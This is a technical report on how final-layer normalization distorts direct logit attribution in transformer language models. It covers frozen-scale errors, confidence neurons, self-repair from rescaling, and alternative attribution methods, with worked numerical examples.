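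The models also differ. GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters and uses LayerNorm, whereas Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 use RMSNorm. The type of normalization should matter little, because the identity for the error is the same for both. In a model with more heads, each head probably has a smaller share of the residual stream, but its scores are probably smaller too, so the relative error doesn't necessarily fall. The choice of position may also contribute, since Baroni and colleagues used positions throughout ordinary text, while Chlenski and colleagues used only the position where an answer begins.

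Measuring the direct effect of every head in a Qwen model on both the BoolQ log-odds and the correct token's logit would largely settle the cause of the gap. The main cause would be the type of change if the error stayed near 50% for both targets, or the choice of target if the error were lower for the log-odds.

### What a 49% error means for rankings

Researchers often use the scores only to rank heads and choose a few for closer study. The ranking can be perfect even when the average error is large. For example, three heads might have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for a target of 10 logits. Each head could have 2% of the stream's squared length, or the shares could be 5%, 1% and 0%.

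| Head | Score | Direct effect, equal shares | Direct effect, unequal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In both cases the errors add up to 0.6 and the direct effects to 1.2, so the normalized error is 50%. The ranking changes only in the case with unequal shares, where the first head drops to second place.

In general, a head $i$ with a higher score than head $j$ has a lower direct effect only if

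$$D_i - D_j < L\,(p_i - p_j)$$

Whether the error changes the ranking of heads depends on how much the shares $p_i$ vary, not on their average size. Baroni and colleagues report no rank correlation with the 49%, so that figure can't be used to tell whether the ranking changes in GPT-2. A researcher can check by computing $p_i$ for each head on the list. If the gaps between the top heads are larger than the differences in $L p_i$, the error doesn't change their order. The order of heads near zero is usually unreliable, and so is the choice of which heads pass a fixed threshold.

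The error does much less damage when the question is which tokens a single component promotes. With $\rho = \sigma(r)/\sigma(r - c)$ for the ratio of the scales, the identity from the earlier derivation gives, for each token $t$,

$$\mathrm{DE}_t = \rho\, s_t - (\rho - 1)\, z_t$$

where $s_t$ is the component's score and $z_t$ the logit without its bias terms. If the removal shrinks the scale by about 2%, the direct effects are 1.02 times the scores minus 0.02 times the model's own logits. Among tokens with similar logits, the last term is nearly constant, so the pattern across tokens hardly changes.

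This fits the results of Hanna et al. (2023). *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* found that a neuron's projection onto the vocabulary and its direct effect had similar patterns over the possible years but different magnitudes. The similar patterns support using the projection to identify which years a neuron promotes. They don't show that the scores rank different heads correctly, because the ratio $\rho$ is the same for every token but differs between components.

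### Errors that do not come from the scale

A score can also mislead when the scale hardly changes, because a later layer may cancel what an earlier one wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak et al., 2023) describes such a case in a small four-layer transformer, where later heads consistently remove the output of an earlier head. Direct logit attribution credits the earlier head with a contribution that is mostly gone by the end, and the later heads' scores largely reflect the removal.

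The two-entry model shows how this differs from the error of a frozen scale. Its stream is $(3, 4)$ and its logit for A is $10\,r_1/|r| = 6$. If an early head also writes $(1.5, 0)$, and a later head reads that output and writes $(-1.5, 0)$ to cancel it, the stream and the logit stay the same, but the early head scores 3 and the later head scores −3.

Subtracting only the early head's output from the final stream leaves $(1.5, 4)$, which gives a logit of 3.51. The head's direct effect is therefore 2.49, about 0.5 less than the value of 3 obtained with the frozen scale. But if the early head writes nothing when the model runs, the later head has nothing to cancel, so it also writes nothing and the logit stays at 6. The early head's total effect is therefore 0, and the later head's response accounts for the difference between the direct and total effects.

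The scores correctly divide the sum between the heads. Measured at the final scale, the early head wrote something that added 3 logits, and the later head subtracted it. The mistake is to treat either score alone as a measure of that head's importance.

Besides erasure, direct and total effects can also differ because other components take over when a researcher disables a head. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions. They found that direct effects tracked total effects only loosely. Recomputing the scale of the final normalization would not have closed that gap, because direct effects would still leave out how later layers respond.

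Another experiment by Baroni and colleagues also suggests that normalization is not the main obstacle to predicting total effects. They tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping activations, on 480 prompts of the missing-name task. For each prompt, they swapped the residual stream before each layer with the stream from a matching prompt that had the names in a different order, then compared the estimated change in the logit difference with the actual change. The estimates were no better in the model without normalization, where the average improvement per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. Baroni and colleagues conclude that other nonlinearities, such as the softmax in attention and the MLPs, must be the main limit. Because the experiment concerns gradients and swaps of the whole stream, it provides little evidence about the scores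 of single heads, but it is a reason not to blame every mismatch on normalization.

### A test that tells the causes apart

The erasure example suggests a test in two steps. Start with the frozen-scale score $D$ of a component at the position of the prediction.

1. Subtract the component's output from the recorded final stream, recompute the scale and read the target again. The drop in the target is the direct effect.
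2. Run the model again without the component's output at that position, and let all later layers respond. The drop in the target is now the total effect, $\mathrm{TE}$.

The gap between the score and the total effect then splits exactly:

$$D - \mathrm{TE} = (D - \mathrm{DE}) + (\mathrm{DE} - \mathrm{TE})$$

The first bracket is the error from freezing the scale, and the second is the response of the later layers. For the early head in the example, the gap splits as $3 = 0.51 + 2.49$, so erasure by the later layers accounts for 83% of it.

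Both brackets are needed even if the score and the total effect agree. Suppose a head has a score of 0.5, a direct effect of 0.2 and a total effect of 0.5. The frozen scale overstates the direct effect by 0.3, and later layers happen to add the same amount, so the score and the total effect might not agree on another prompt.

The two steps have to make the same change. If the first deletes the head's output and the second replaces it with its average, the second bracket mixes the response of later layers with the difference between the two replacements. Many experiments disable a head at every position, which also removes what it wrote at earlier tokens for later heads to read. Those effects have nothing to do with the component's score at the last position, so a researcher should first disable the head at the last position alone, then everywhere, and report the two results separately.

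Normalizations also affect the second bracket, because each later layer reads a normalized copy of the stream, and removing a component changes the scales used to normalize it. A third run, with these scales frozen at their recorded values, shows how much of the response comes from changes in them. The final normalization must still recompute its scale in that run, or the result will again include the error from the first bracket.

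The last layer can be used to check the code. Only the final normalization comes between the last MLP layer and the unembedding, so that layer's direct and total effects at the position of the prediction must be equal, apart from rounding. In GPT-2, the two effects can differ for heads in the last attention layer, because the last MLP layer takes their output as input. In Pythia models, the attention and MLP of a layer work in parallel, so the two effects must also match for heads in the last layer. A mismatch where the effects should be equal means that the two steps used different positions, different replacements or an incomplete record of the final stream.

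## Components that act by changing the scale

Some components score close to zero for every token, yet removing them changes all the probabilities, as with component $b$ in the two-entry model. The best-studied examples are neurons in the last MLP layer that lower a model's confidence in its predictions, called confidence neurons or entropy neurons. Attribution with a frozen scale misses most of their effect. Removing an attention head usually lowers the scale, which enlarges the remaining components' contributions and can look as if those components had compensated for the loss.

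### How a neuron can lower confidence without favouring a token

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the vocabulary:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it is largest when all tokens are equally likely.

Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, and the residual stream has a length of 100 and gives the first token a logit 3 higher than the second. A neuron now adds a vector of length 30, at right angles to the stream and to both readout directions. This lowers the model's confidence in four steps:

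1. The dot product of each readout direction with the stream stays the same, because the new vector adds nothing to it.
2. The length of the stream rises to $\sqrt{100^2 + 30^2} \approx 104.4$, so the scale rises by 4.4%.
3. The final normalization divides by this larger scale, and the logit difference falls from 3 to 2.87.
4. The softmax turns the smaller difference into a flatter distribution. The probability of the first token falls from 95.3% to 94.7%, and the entropy rises by 9%, from 0.191 to 0.209.

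The neuron's frozen-scale score is zero for both tokens, so its entire direct effect comes from the change in scale. Even if its output weren't exactly at right angles to every readout direction, only the change in scale would matter as long as the output added about the same amount to every logit, because that shared amount cancels in the softmax.

On average, this change barely affects the training loss, which is minus the log of the correct token's probability. The neuron raises the loss by 0.006 if the first token is correct and lowers it by 0.120 if the second is. If the model is well calibrated without the neuron, so that the first token is correct 95.3% of the time, these effects nearly cancel. The average loss then changes by 0.0004, or 0.2%, compared with 9% for the entropy, because a calibrated model's average loss is already at its minimum with respect to a common rescaling of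 the logits, and a small rescaling has only a second-order effect on it. Researchers who look only at the average loss can therefore miss a confidence neuron even if they recompute the scale.

### Finding confidence neurons in the weights

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) credits two earlier groups with noticing these neurons. Katz and Belinkov found neurons with large output weights that hardly interact with the unembedding, and guessed that they add a constant bias to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues found them again in GPT-2 models and showed that raising their activations changes the entropy more than raising those of other neurons does. Neither group explained the mechanism or measured what the neurons do at their natural activations.

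Stolfo and colleagues looked only at the last MLP layer, because nothing comes between its neurons and the logits except the final normalization and the unembedding. A neuron writes a fixed vector $v$ times its activation, so they could search the weights without running the model. They looked for neurons with a large $|v|$ and a low value of

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(v) = \mathrm{Var}_t\left(\frac{u_t \cdot v}{|u_t|\,|v|}\right)$$

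where $u_t$ is the readout direction of token $t$ and the variance runs over the vocabulary. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the neuron's output and the readout direction. A low variance means that this cosine is nearly the same for all tokens, so the neuron does little to separate them. The combination is odd because training usually includes weight decay. A neuron that keeps a large output vector despite this penalty on large weights probably helps the model in some way that its logit scores don't show.

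The explanation lies in the unembedding. In GPT-2 Small it turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, so every direction in the residual stream could in principle affect the output. Stolfo and colleagues used a singular value decomposition, which finds a set of perpendicular directions and the factor by which the matrix stretches a vector along each one. Sorted from largest to smallest, these factors dropped sharply to almost zero around number 755. A vector along one of the last dozen directions therefore changes the logits very little, however long it is. Stolfo and colleagues call these directions an effective null space, and the confidence neurons write almost exclusively into it.

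A model gives up some capacity to distinguish tokens by leaving these directions almost unused. Stolfo and colleagues found that training with dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero, produces a larger null space. They suggest this may encourage confidence neurons to form, but they did not test this idea thoroughly.

### The same ablation with two different scales

To measure what a neuron does on real text, Stolfo and colleagues replaced its activation with its average. They then computed the loss twice, once with the scale recomputed and once with the original scale. They took the absolute change in loss at each token before averaging, so that increases on some tokens would not cancel decreases on others. They used 25,600 tokens from C4, a large collection of web pages.

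They call the result with the scale frozen the direct effect and the result with the scale recomputed the total effect. In the usual terminology of direct logit attribution, which this report has used so far, the recomputed result is the direct effect, which for a last-layer neuron equals the total effect.

For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two results did not differ significantly. For six selected confidence neurons they differed substantially, and for some of the six the frozen-scale result was only a small fraction of the recomputed one. Stolfo and colleagues summarize the difference as

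$$1 - \frac{\text{average change in loss with the frozen scale}}{\text{average change in loss with the recomputed scale}}$$

For confidence neurons this fraction was around 80% in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, so ablation with a frozen scale reproduced only about a fifth of the change. In Pythia and Gemma it was around 40%, so most of the change remained when the scale was frozen. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training settings explain the gap. They studied GPT-2 Small and Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. The LLaMA result also shows that the mechanism doesn't need LayerNorm's mean subtraction, because LLaMA uses RMSNorm, which omits it.

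The null space helps predict which neurons work this way. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the neurons with the largest share of their output in the bottom 12 directions also had the largest fractions. Stolfo and colleagues found a similar group in LLaMA2 7B using the bottom 40 of its 4,096 directions. Ablating those neurons changed the entropy of LLaMA's predictions but rarely changed the most likely token.

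The result for random neurons fits the formula for small components. If a neuron writes in a random direction, its error is roughly its score multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the readout direction and the stream, which is usually well below 1. Attention heads had a larger average error, 49% in GPT-2 Small, probably because their outputs tend to point along the stream.

### Hedging and repeated text

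One of the strongest confidence neurons in GPT-2 Small is number 2378 in the last layer. Stolfo and colleagues compared the loss on individual tokens with and without the neuron's activation capped at its average. Without the cap, the loss was slightly higher where the model was right and much lower where it was confidently wrong. In one C4 text, for example, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the resulting spike in loss. The two-token example shows the same asymmetry: the loss rises by 0.006 when the model is right and falls by 0.120 when it is wrong.

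The effect is much larger on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues built 100 sequences, each made of 100 tokens from C4 followed by the same 100 tokens again. On the second pass the model can copy what followed each token the first time, so its loss and entropy drop. The average activations of four of the six confidence neurons also changed substantially. Capping neuron 2378's activation at its average from the first pass lowered the entropy on the second pass by up to 70%.

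Capping two of the other neurons raised the entropy slightly, so some confidence neurons can make a model more confident. A neuron could do this by cancelling part of what the stream already has in the null space, which lowers the scale.

Stolfo and colleagues also traced what activates neuron 2378. Copying from earlier text depends on induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. When they forced one such head in layer 5 to attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation fell considerably. Doing the same to two more induction heads brought it close to its level on the first pass. The layer 5 head therefore affects the final scale through a neuron six layers later. This influence is part of the head's total effect, but recomputing the scale after subtracting the head's output from the final stream would not reveal it.

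A neuron can change the output's entropy without working through the scale. Stolfo and colleagues describe a second group, token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the log of the token's frequency in text. One in Pythia 410M makes the model less confident by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Because the model overpredicts common tokens, this brings its output closer to the real frequencies. The neuron changes different tokens' logits by different amounts, so its frozen-scale scores capture much of its effect.

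### Removing LayerNorm disables the neurons

If confidence neurons act through the scale, they should stop working in a model whose scale is constant. Baroni and colleagues tested this on their versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm. They ranked last-layer neurons by $|v|$ divided by $\mathrm{LogitVar}(v)$. In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons ranked highest in the original model, in a control with ordinary fine-tuning, and in the model without LayerNorm.

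They then replaced the activations of all three neurons with their averages on 1,000 sequences from The Pile. In the original model the entropy fell by over 3%, while the loss changed by only 0.1%. In the control model the effect was smaller. In the model without LayerNorm, neither the entropy nor the loss changed.

This is strong evidence for the mechanism because little else about the neurons had changed. In the model without LayerNorm, they still had large output weights and wrote mainly into the null space, but they could no longer affect the scale. The 3% is probably not their whole contribution to entropy. Replacing an activation with its average preserves its average contribution to the scale, so the experiment measures only the part that varies with the text.

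The models without LayerNorm are also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell nearly 12%, from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues found that the disabled confidence neurons can't fully explain this. When they ablated the top three neurons in the fine-tuned control version of GPT-2 Small, its entropy matched that of the model without LayerNorm, at about 2.785, but the losses still differed by about 0.06, or 2%. They suggest that attention and MLP layers may also handle uncertainty less well when the size of their inputs is no longer normalized.

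GPT-2 XL may be an exception. Baroni and colleagues report that ablating its top three neurons "caused confidence to increase rather than decrease", unlike in the smaller models. But the fall in entropy in GPT-2 Medium is also an increase in confidence. They may have meant that entropy rose in GPT-2 XL. If so, its top three neurons would on balance make the model more confident.

### When a smaller scale looks like self-repair

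Language models often lose less performance than expected when a researcher removes a component, an effect called self-repair. Some self-repair happens because later layers change their outputs, like the backup heads in Wang and colleagues' missing-name task. The final normalization causes another part of it without changing the other components' outputs.

In an earlier example, a head has a direct logit attribution of 0.5 for a logit of 15, and removing it shrinks the scale by about 2%. The logit falls by only about 0.2, so about 0.3 appears to have been repaired. That 0.3 comes from the smaller scale, which increases the remaining contributions, totaling 14.5, by about 2%.

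*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* measured how much of the repair comes from this source. For each attention head, the study replaced the output with one from an unrelated text and ran the rest of the model again. It defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta \text{logit} - \Delta \text{score}$$

where both terms are for the correct next token, the logits are centred, and the score uses the original scale. The study then subtracted the changes in the scores of all later heads and MLP layers. The remainder is the part due to the new scale.

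The experiment used six GPT-2 and Pythia models on text from The Pile, with up to a million tokens per model. For each head, the analysis included only the 2% of tokens where its score was highest, because a head may do nothing relevant on most other tokens. In the later layers, rescaling offset about 30% of a head's score on average.

That figure is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the paper defines it inconsistently. It is calculated as the recovery due to rescaling divided by the head's original score, but the introduction and discussion describe it as a share of the self-repair. If a head scores 1 and the model recovers 0.6, of which 0.3 is due to rescaling, the figure is 30% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

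Second, the study limited the percentage on each token to between 0 and 100 before averaging. Without this limit and the selection of tokens, some heads had averages in the thousands of percent, because many scores are close to zero. But the limit counts every case in which rescaling made the loss worse as 0%. If rescaling offset 60% of the score on half the tokens and added 60% to the loss on the other half, the true average would be zero, but the limited average would be 30%. The paper recommends treating its number as evidence that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement.

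How the tokens were selected probably raises the share too. When a head strongly promotes the correct token, other components often do the same, so the head's output is more closely aligned with the residual stream and removing it shrinks the scale more.

The rest of the repair comes partly from later neurons that change their output. Some of these neurons normally erase part of what the head wrote. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's score in over 40% of the selected cases.

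### Does newer evidence contradict the 30%?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) find a far smaller role for rescaling. They argue that self-repair reflects connections already active in the intact model. Some later neurons always counteract what an earlier component writes, so ablating that component also removes their counteracting effect.

The researchers tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements as true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for slightly over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers gradually moved these neurons' activations from their values for one statement to their values for its partner, and sometimes well beyond. At each step, they measured how much a later neuron contributed to the verdict.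 They call the change in this contribution "recruitment".

In an appendix they checked whether the final normalization could explain the recruitment. If it only multiplied a later neuron's contribution $E$ by a factor $g$, the change would be $(g - 1)E$. Rescaling explained the largest share of the change for a neuron in Qwen2.5-7B whose contribution to the correct verdict on true statements went from −2.86 in the intact model to +4.08 after the strongest intervention. The scale had grown, so $g$ was 0.890, and rescaling predicted a change of $(0.890 - 1) \times (-2.86) \approx 0.31$. This is 4.5% of the observed change of 6.94, and a positive factor can't change the sign of a contribution.

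The calculation covered three neurons, one each from Llama, Gemma and Qwen, on true and false statements and at two strengths. In six of the twelve cases, rescaling predicted a change in the wrong direction. Where the core neurons stayed within their natural range, rescaling accounted for at most 0.6% of the change.

The 30% and the 4.5% describe different experiments:

| | *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* | Ahmad and colleagues |
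|---|---|---|
| Models in the comparison | Six GPT-2 and Pythia models | Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, all instruction-tuned |
| Text | Ordinary text from The Pile | Paired true and false statements |
| What the researchers altered | One attention head | One or two MLP neurons |
| Intervention | Replacement with output from unrelated text | Shift towards or beyond the value for the opposite statement |
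| What they measured | Part of the change in the whole logit | Change in one later neuron's contribution |
| Share due to rescaling | About 30% of the head's score | At most 4.5% of the recruitment |

The choice of intervention matters because replacing a head's output with an unrelated one usually reduces the norm of the residual stream. Shifting a neuron to its opposite value need not reduce the norm, and shifting it further can increase it. Ahmad and colleagues write that their check does not carry over to interventions that delete a component, which they would still test with a frozen scale.

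What is measured may matter just as much. For the head that scores 0.5, a 2% change in the scale adds about 0.3 to the correct token's logit because it enlarges all the remaining contributions at once. A single backup neuron that contributes 0.4 gains only 0.008. If that neuron also changes its output so that it contributes 0.5, rescaling explains about 8% of its increase, even though the same rescaling offsets about 60% of the head's score in the whole logit.

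The two results don't conflict. Ahmad and colleagues give good evidence that rescaling did not cause the recruitment of the neurons they checked, but this doesn't lower the estimate for deleted heads. For a closer comparison, one could delete Ahmad and colleagues' core neurons and measure the change in the whole verdict, once with a frozen scale and once with a recomputed one.

### Ablating each component twice

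*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* suggests freezing LayerNorm during ablation as one way to avoid artificial repair. This helps measure what an attention head writes towards a token, but it would make a confidence neuron look unimportant. Running the ablation both with and without LayerNorm frozen avoids having to decide in advance which kind of component is being ablated.

For a component with output $c$ and replacement $c'$, the test has four steps:

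1. Record the final stream $r$, its scale $\sigma(r)$ and the output $c$ at the position of the prediction.
2. Form the altered stream $r' = r - c + c'$. The average output is usually a better replacement than zero, which tends to change the stream's length more.
3. Compute the logits from $r'$ twice, first dividing by the old scale $\sigma(r)$ and then by the new scale $\sigma(r')$.
4. For both versions, report the change in the target, the change in entropy and the average absolute change in loss per token.

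These steps need only recorded vectors. To get the total effect of a component before the last MLP layer, a researcher has to rerun the later layers and then apply both scales to the resulting final stream. Only the final normalization should differ between the two versions.

The table shows the results the test would give for three components in a model with a two-token vocabulary, a logit difference of 3 and an entropy of 0.191. For simplicity, the test here replaces each component with zero.

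| Component removed | Change in scale | Logit difference, frozen | Logit difference, recomputed | Entropy, frozen | Entropy, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence neuron with a score of 0 | −4% | 3.00 | 3.13 | 0.191 | 0.175 |
| Head with a score of 0.3 that points partly along the stream | −4% | 2.70 | 2.81 | 0.235 | 0.218 |
| Head with a score of 0.3 that doesn't affect the scale | 0% | 2.70 | 2.70 | 0.235 | 0.235 |

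The new scale adds a little over 0.1 to the logit difference in each of the first two rows. This is the entire effect for the neuron, and for the head it offsets more than a third of the loss. A token frequency neuron would change the entropy in both versions, unlike a neuron that works only through the scale.

Reporting both numbers is better than reporting only their ratio, which becomes unstable when the recomputed effect is close to zero. In a model with RMSNorm and no output bias, both versions must predict the same top token at every position, so a difference that rounding can't explain means there is a mistake in the code.

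Testing every neuron is feasible but often unnecessary. In the last layer, good candidates are neurons with a large $|v|$ and a low LogitVar, which can both be computed from the weights. Other components are candidates if they account for a large share of the stream's squared length but their scores are nearly equal for all tokens. A random sample of components of the same type provides a baseline, as the 100 random neurons did for Stolfo and colleagues.

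The choice of text can matter more than the choice of candidates. Neuron 2378 had its largest effect on repeated sequences, where the model was unusually confident, so an average over ordinary web pages would understate how large its effect can be. A researcher studying a particular task should run both ablations on prompts from that task.

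## Alternatives to a frozen scale

A frozen-scale score leaves out a component's effect on the divisor. Other methods include that effect, but each compares the final stream with a different alternative, so their scores also differ from one another. In the two-entry model, where $a = (3, 0)$, $b = (0, 4)$ and the logit of token A is $f(r) = 10\,r_1/|r| = 6$, component $b$ can score 0, −2, −3.84 or −4 depending on the method.

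### Recomputing the scale

The direct effect answers a narrow question: what would the logit be if one output were missing from the final stream and all the others stayed the same? If $L$ is the target, $D$ the component's frozen-scale score, and $p$ and $q$ its projection on the stream and its own length, both as fractions of the stream's length, then, ignoring $\epsilon$,

$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = f(r) - f(r - c) = L - \frac{L - D}{\sqrt{1 - 2p + q^2}}$$

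A researcher who already has the scores needs only $p$ and $q$ for each component.

Direct effects don't add up to a fixed total. If every component pointed along the stream, removing any one of them would leave the stream's direction unchanged, so every direct effect would be zero. If the components were many, small and orthogonal to one another, their direct effects would sum to about half the logit, because each error would be about $-Lq^2/2$ and the values of $q^2$ would sum to 1.

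The researcher also has to choose what replaces the component's output. Replacing it with zero measures the effect of everything the component writes, including any part that is the same in every text. Using its average over a set of reference texts keeps that constant part and measures only the effect of what is specific to the current text. Suppose $b$ averages $(0, 3)$. The stream then becomes $(3, 3)$ and the logit 7.07, so the direct effect is −1.07, compared with −4 when $b$ is replaced with zero. The other −2.93 comes from the constant part of $b$.

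Using the average doesn't always preserve the scale, though. If $b$ wrote $(0, 4)$ in half the texts and $(0, -4)$ in the other half, its average would be zero, so replacing its output with the average would be the same as replacing it with zero.

The choice between zeros and averages matters more when later layers run again, because they may then receive a stream unlike any in training. Gema and colleagues therefore use averages, which they compute from 50 trials. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, used zeros to stay comparable with earlier work and acknowledge the risk. To check their method, they compared its scores for all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B with those from activation patching, which copies a component's output from one run into another. On 200 prompts of the missing-name task, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80 and shared 14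 of their top 20 heads.

Measuring total effects also takes much more compute, since each component needs its own run. Jantsch and colleagues' method instead carries the readout direction backwards through the network once. On a question-answering dataset with long passages, it took 129 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B, while activation patching took 5,371. But their method freezes the scale of every RMSNorm along the way, so it follows effects through later layers faster but does not reduce the error at the final normalization.

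### Taking the gradient through the normalization

The gradient of the target, with the scale free to vary, gives a component the score

$$g(c) = D - Lp$$

The gradient of the target logit with respect to a component's output measures how sensitive the logit is to a small change in that output. One backward pass from the logit to the final residual stream is enough for all components. *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (2019) gives the full gradient for LayerNorm.

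The gradient accurately estimates the effect of removing a component only if the component is small. It gives $a$ a score of 3.84, but removing $a$ causes a drop of 6 logits. If $a$ is split into ten neurons that each write $(0.3, 0)$, the gradient gives each neuron 0.384, and removing one causes a drop of 0.405 logits, so the estimate is about 5% too low instead of 36%.

The scores sum to zero, apart from a trace that $\epsilon$ leaves. Researchers who explain predictions by scoring a model's inputs ran into this property as a problem, because many of their methods rest on an axiom of conservation (also called completeness or efficiency), which requires the scores to sum to the output. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, calculated how much of the sum survives a backward pass through the core of LayerNorm. With $x_i$ for the entries that go in, $y_i$ for the entries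 that come out and $R$ for gradient times value,

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]} \sum_i R(y_i)$$

If the variance is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.00001, only one part in 100,000 is left. They fixed this by treating the scale, along with the attention weights, as a constant in the backward pass. At the final normalization, this gives the frozen-scale score, so a separate line of research arrived at the same rule as direct logit attribution. It chose the rule to make the scores add up, which does not show whether they predict the effect of removing something.

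*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the rule for language models, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies it to an image classifier but also holds the mean constant. The backward pass then no longer accounts for the mean subtraction, so the sum is off by the same mean term that was missing from Bruijns and colleagues' formula.

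Jantsch and colleagues measured the gap between the summed scores and the logit when the gradient runs through a whole language model to its input embeddings. On 200 factual prompts, the normalized gap was 1.01 for ordinary gradient times input, about what a sum of zero would give. Their own method, which freezes the scales, still had a gap of 0.73. They attribute part of this to their linear approximation of the attention softmax, so freezing every scale does not by itself make the scores add up to the logit over a whole network.

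### Averaging the gradient along a layer's path

A whole layer is usually too large a change for a single gradient. But the change has a beginning and an end, and a researcher can average the gradient over the straight line between them. If layer $\ell$ adds $m_\ell$ to the stream $r_{\ell-1}$ and produces $r_\ell$, then

$$f(r_\ell) - f(r_{\ell-1}) = \bar g_\ell \cdot m_\ell, \qquad \bar g_\ell = \int_0^1 \nabla f(r_{\ell-1} + s\,m_\ell)\,ds$$

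This is exact for layers of any size. The left side is the change in the logit lens reading, which can be computed without the integral. The integral is worth computing because it gives a vector, $\bar g_\ell$, whose dot product with the output of each head or neuron is that component's share of the layer's change.

In the earlier logit lens example, layer 1 moved the stream from $(4, 3)$ to $(6, 8)$ and the reading for A fell from 8 to 6. Suppose one head wrote $(2, 0)$ and another $(0, 5)$. The averaged gradient is about $(0.72, -0.69)$, so the heads score 1.44 and −3.44, which add up to −2, the change in the reading. With the scale frozen at its final value, the same heads score 1 and 0.

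Over all layers, the scores sum to the final logit minus the logit read from the initial embedding. But each score is based on the stream at that layer, and later additions can change a layer's effect on the final logit. Layer 1 has a path-averaged score of −2, but its direct effect, measured by removing it from the final stream of $(16, 12)$, is −0.94.

*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) developed this approach for VideoMamba, a family of video classifiers, and uses it to score patches and frames of a video. VideoMamba is a state-space model, which carries information along a sequence in a running state instead of using attention as a transformer does. It still has a residual stream with a final normalization that divides by the root mean square, so the algebra carries over, although the size of the numbers may not.

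They found that the projection in the gradient removes a part of the readout direction that is 32% to 44% as long as the whole. The median block moved the stream by 23.8% of the stream's length, and the first block moved it by 97%, much too far for a gradient at one point to describe. Accordingly, the path-averaged direction was almost identical to the gradient at the final stream for the last block (a cosine of 0.9997) and furthest from it for the first (0.938).

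The calculation needs no extra run of the model, because it uses only the stream before and after each block. Averaging over 16 points along the path matched an average over 64 to within two parts in ten million, and the blocks' changes added up to the total almost perfectly. With the gradient at the final stream, the sum was only 24% to 35% of what the plain classifier direction gives. The sum over a complete set of components would have been zero, so the remainder presumably comes from the embedding that the blocks start from.

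To test whether the choice of direction improves the explanations, Trędowicz and colleagues ranked the parts of 2,000 clips per dataset. They restored the highest-ranked parts step by step, then deleted them the same way, and took the difference between the model's average scores for the class in the two procedures. A larger difference means a better ranking. The "temporal" version ranks whole frames, the "spatial" version ranks patches within a frame, and the "joint" version ranks all patches across all frames.

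| Dataset and ranking | Plain classifier direction | Gradient at the final stream | Path average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something v2, temporal | 0.156 | 0.151 | 0.154 |
| Something-Something v2, spatial | 0.348 | 0.360 | 0.364 |
| Something-Something v2, joint | 0.373 | 0.384 | 0.390 |
| Kinetics-400, temporal | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| Kinetics-400, spatial | 0.396 | 0.420 | 0.433 |
| Kinetics-400, joint | 0.414 | 0.439 | 0.452 |

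The path average did best in the spatial and joint rankings but did not win either temporal ranking. On Something-Something v2, the plain direction was ahead by a margin too small to mean much, and on Kinetics-400, the gradient at the final stream tied with the path average. The gains are modest. MambaLRP, a rival method that runs backwards through the network, scored 0.451 and 0.536 in the spatial rankings, so handling the final normalization well matters less here than the rest of the method.

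Another test favours the path average more clearly. In clips of pure noise, no frame holds any evidence, so a good method's scores should show no trend from early frames to late ones. For the Something-Something v2 model, the correlation between a frame's score and its position was 0.07 with the path average and −0.30 with the gradient at the final stream, meaning that early frames tended to score higher with the gradient.

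Nobody has run this comparison on a language model. The removed fraction would probably be smaller there because language models can have much wider streams. For a given logit and length of readout direction, the fraction is inversely proportional to the square root of the stream's width, and a stream of 4,096 entries is more than ten times as wide as a small VideoMamba's. Like direct logit attribution, the method also leaves out how later blocks respond to each contribution.

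### Averaging over orders

Path-averaged scores depend on the order in which the layers write. In the two-entry model, if $a$ comes first, it brings the logit of A to 10, and $b$ then lowers it by 4. If $b$ comes first, it contributes nothing, and $a$ then adds 6.

The Shapley value, an idea from the theory of cooperative games, removes this dependence by averaging over all orders. For a component $i$ out of $n$, it is

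$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of the other components and $f(S)$ is the logit that the sum of their outputs would give. In the example:

| Order | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$, then $b$ | 10 | −4 |
| $b$, then $a$ | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 8 | −2 |

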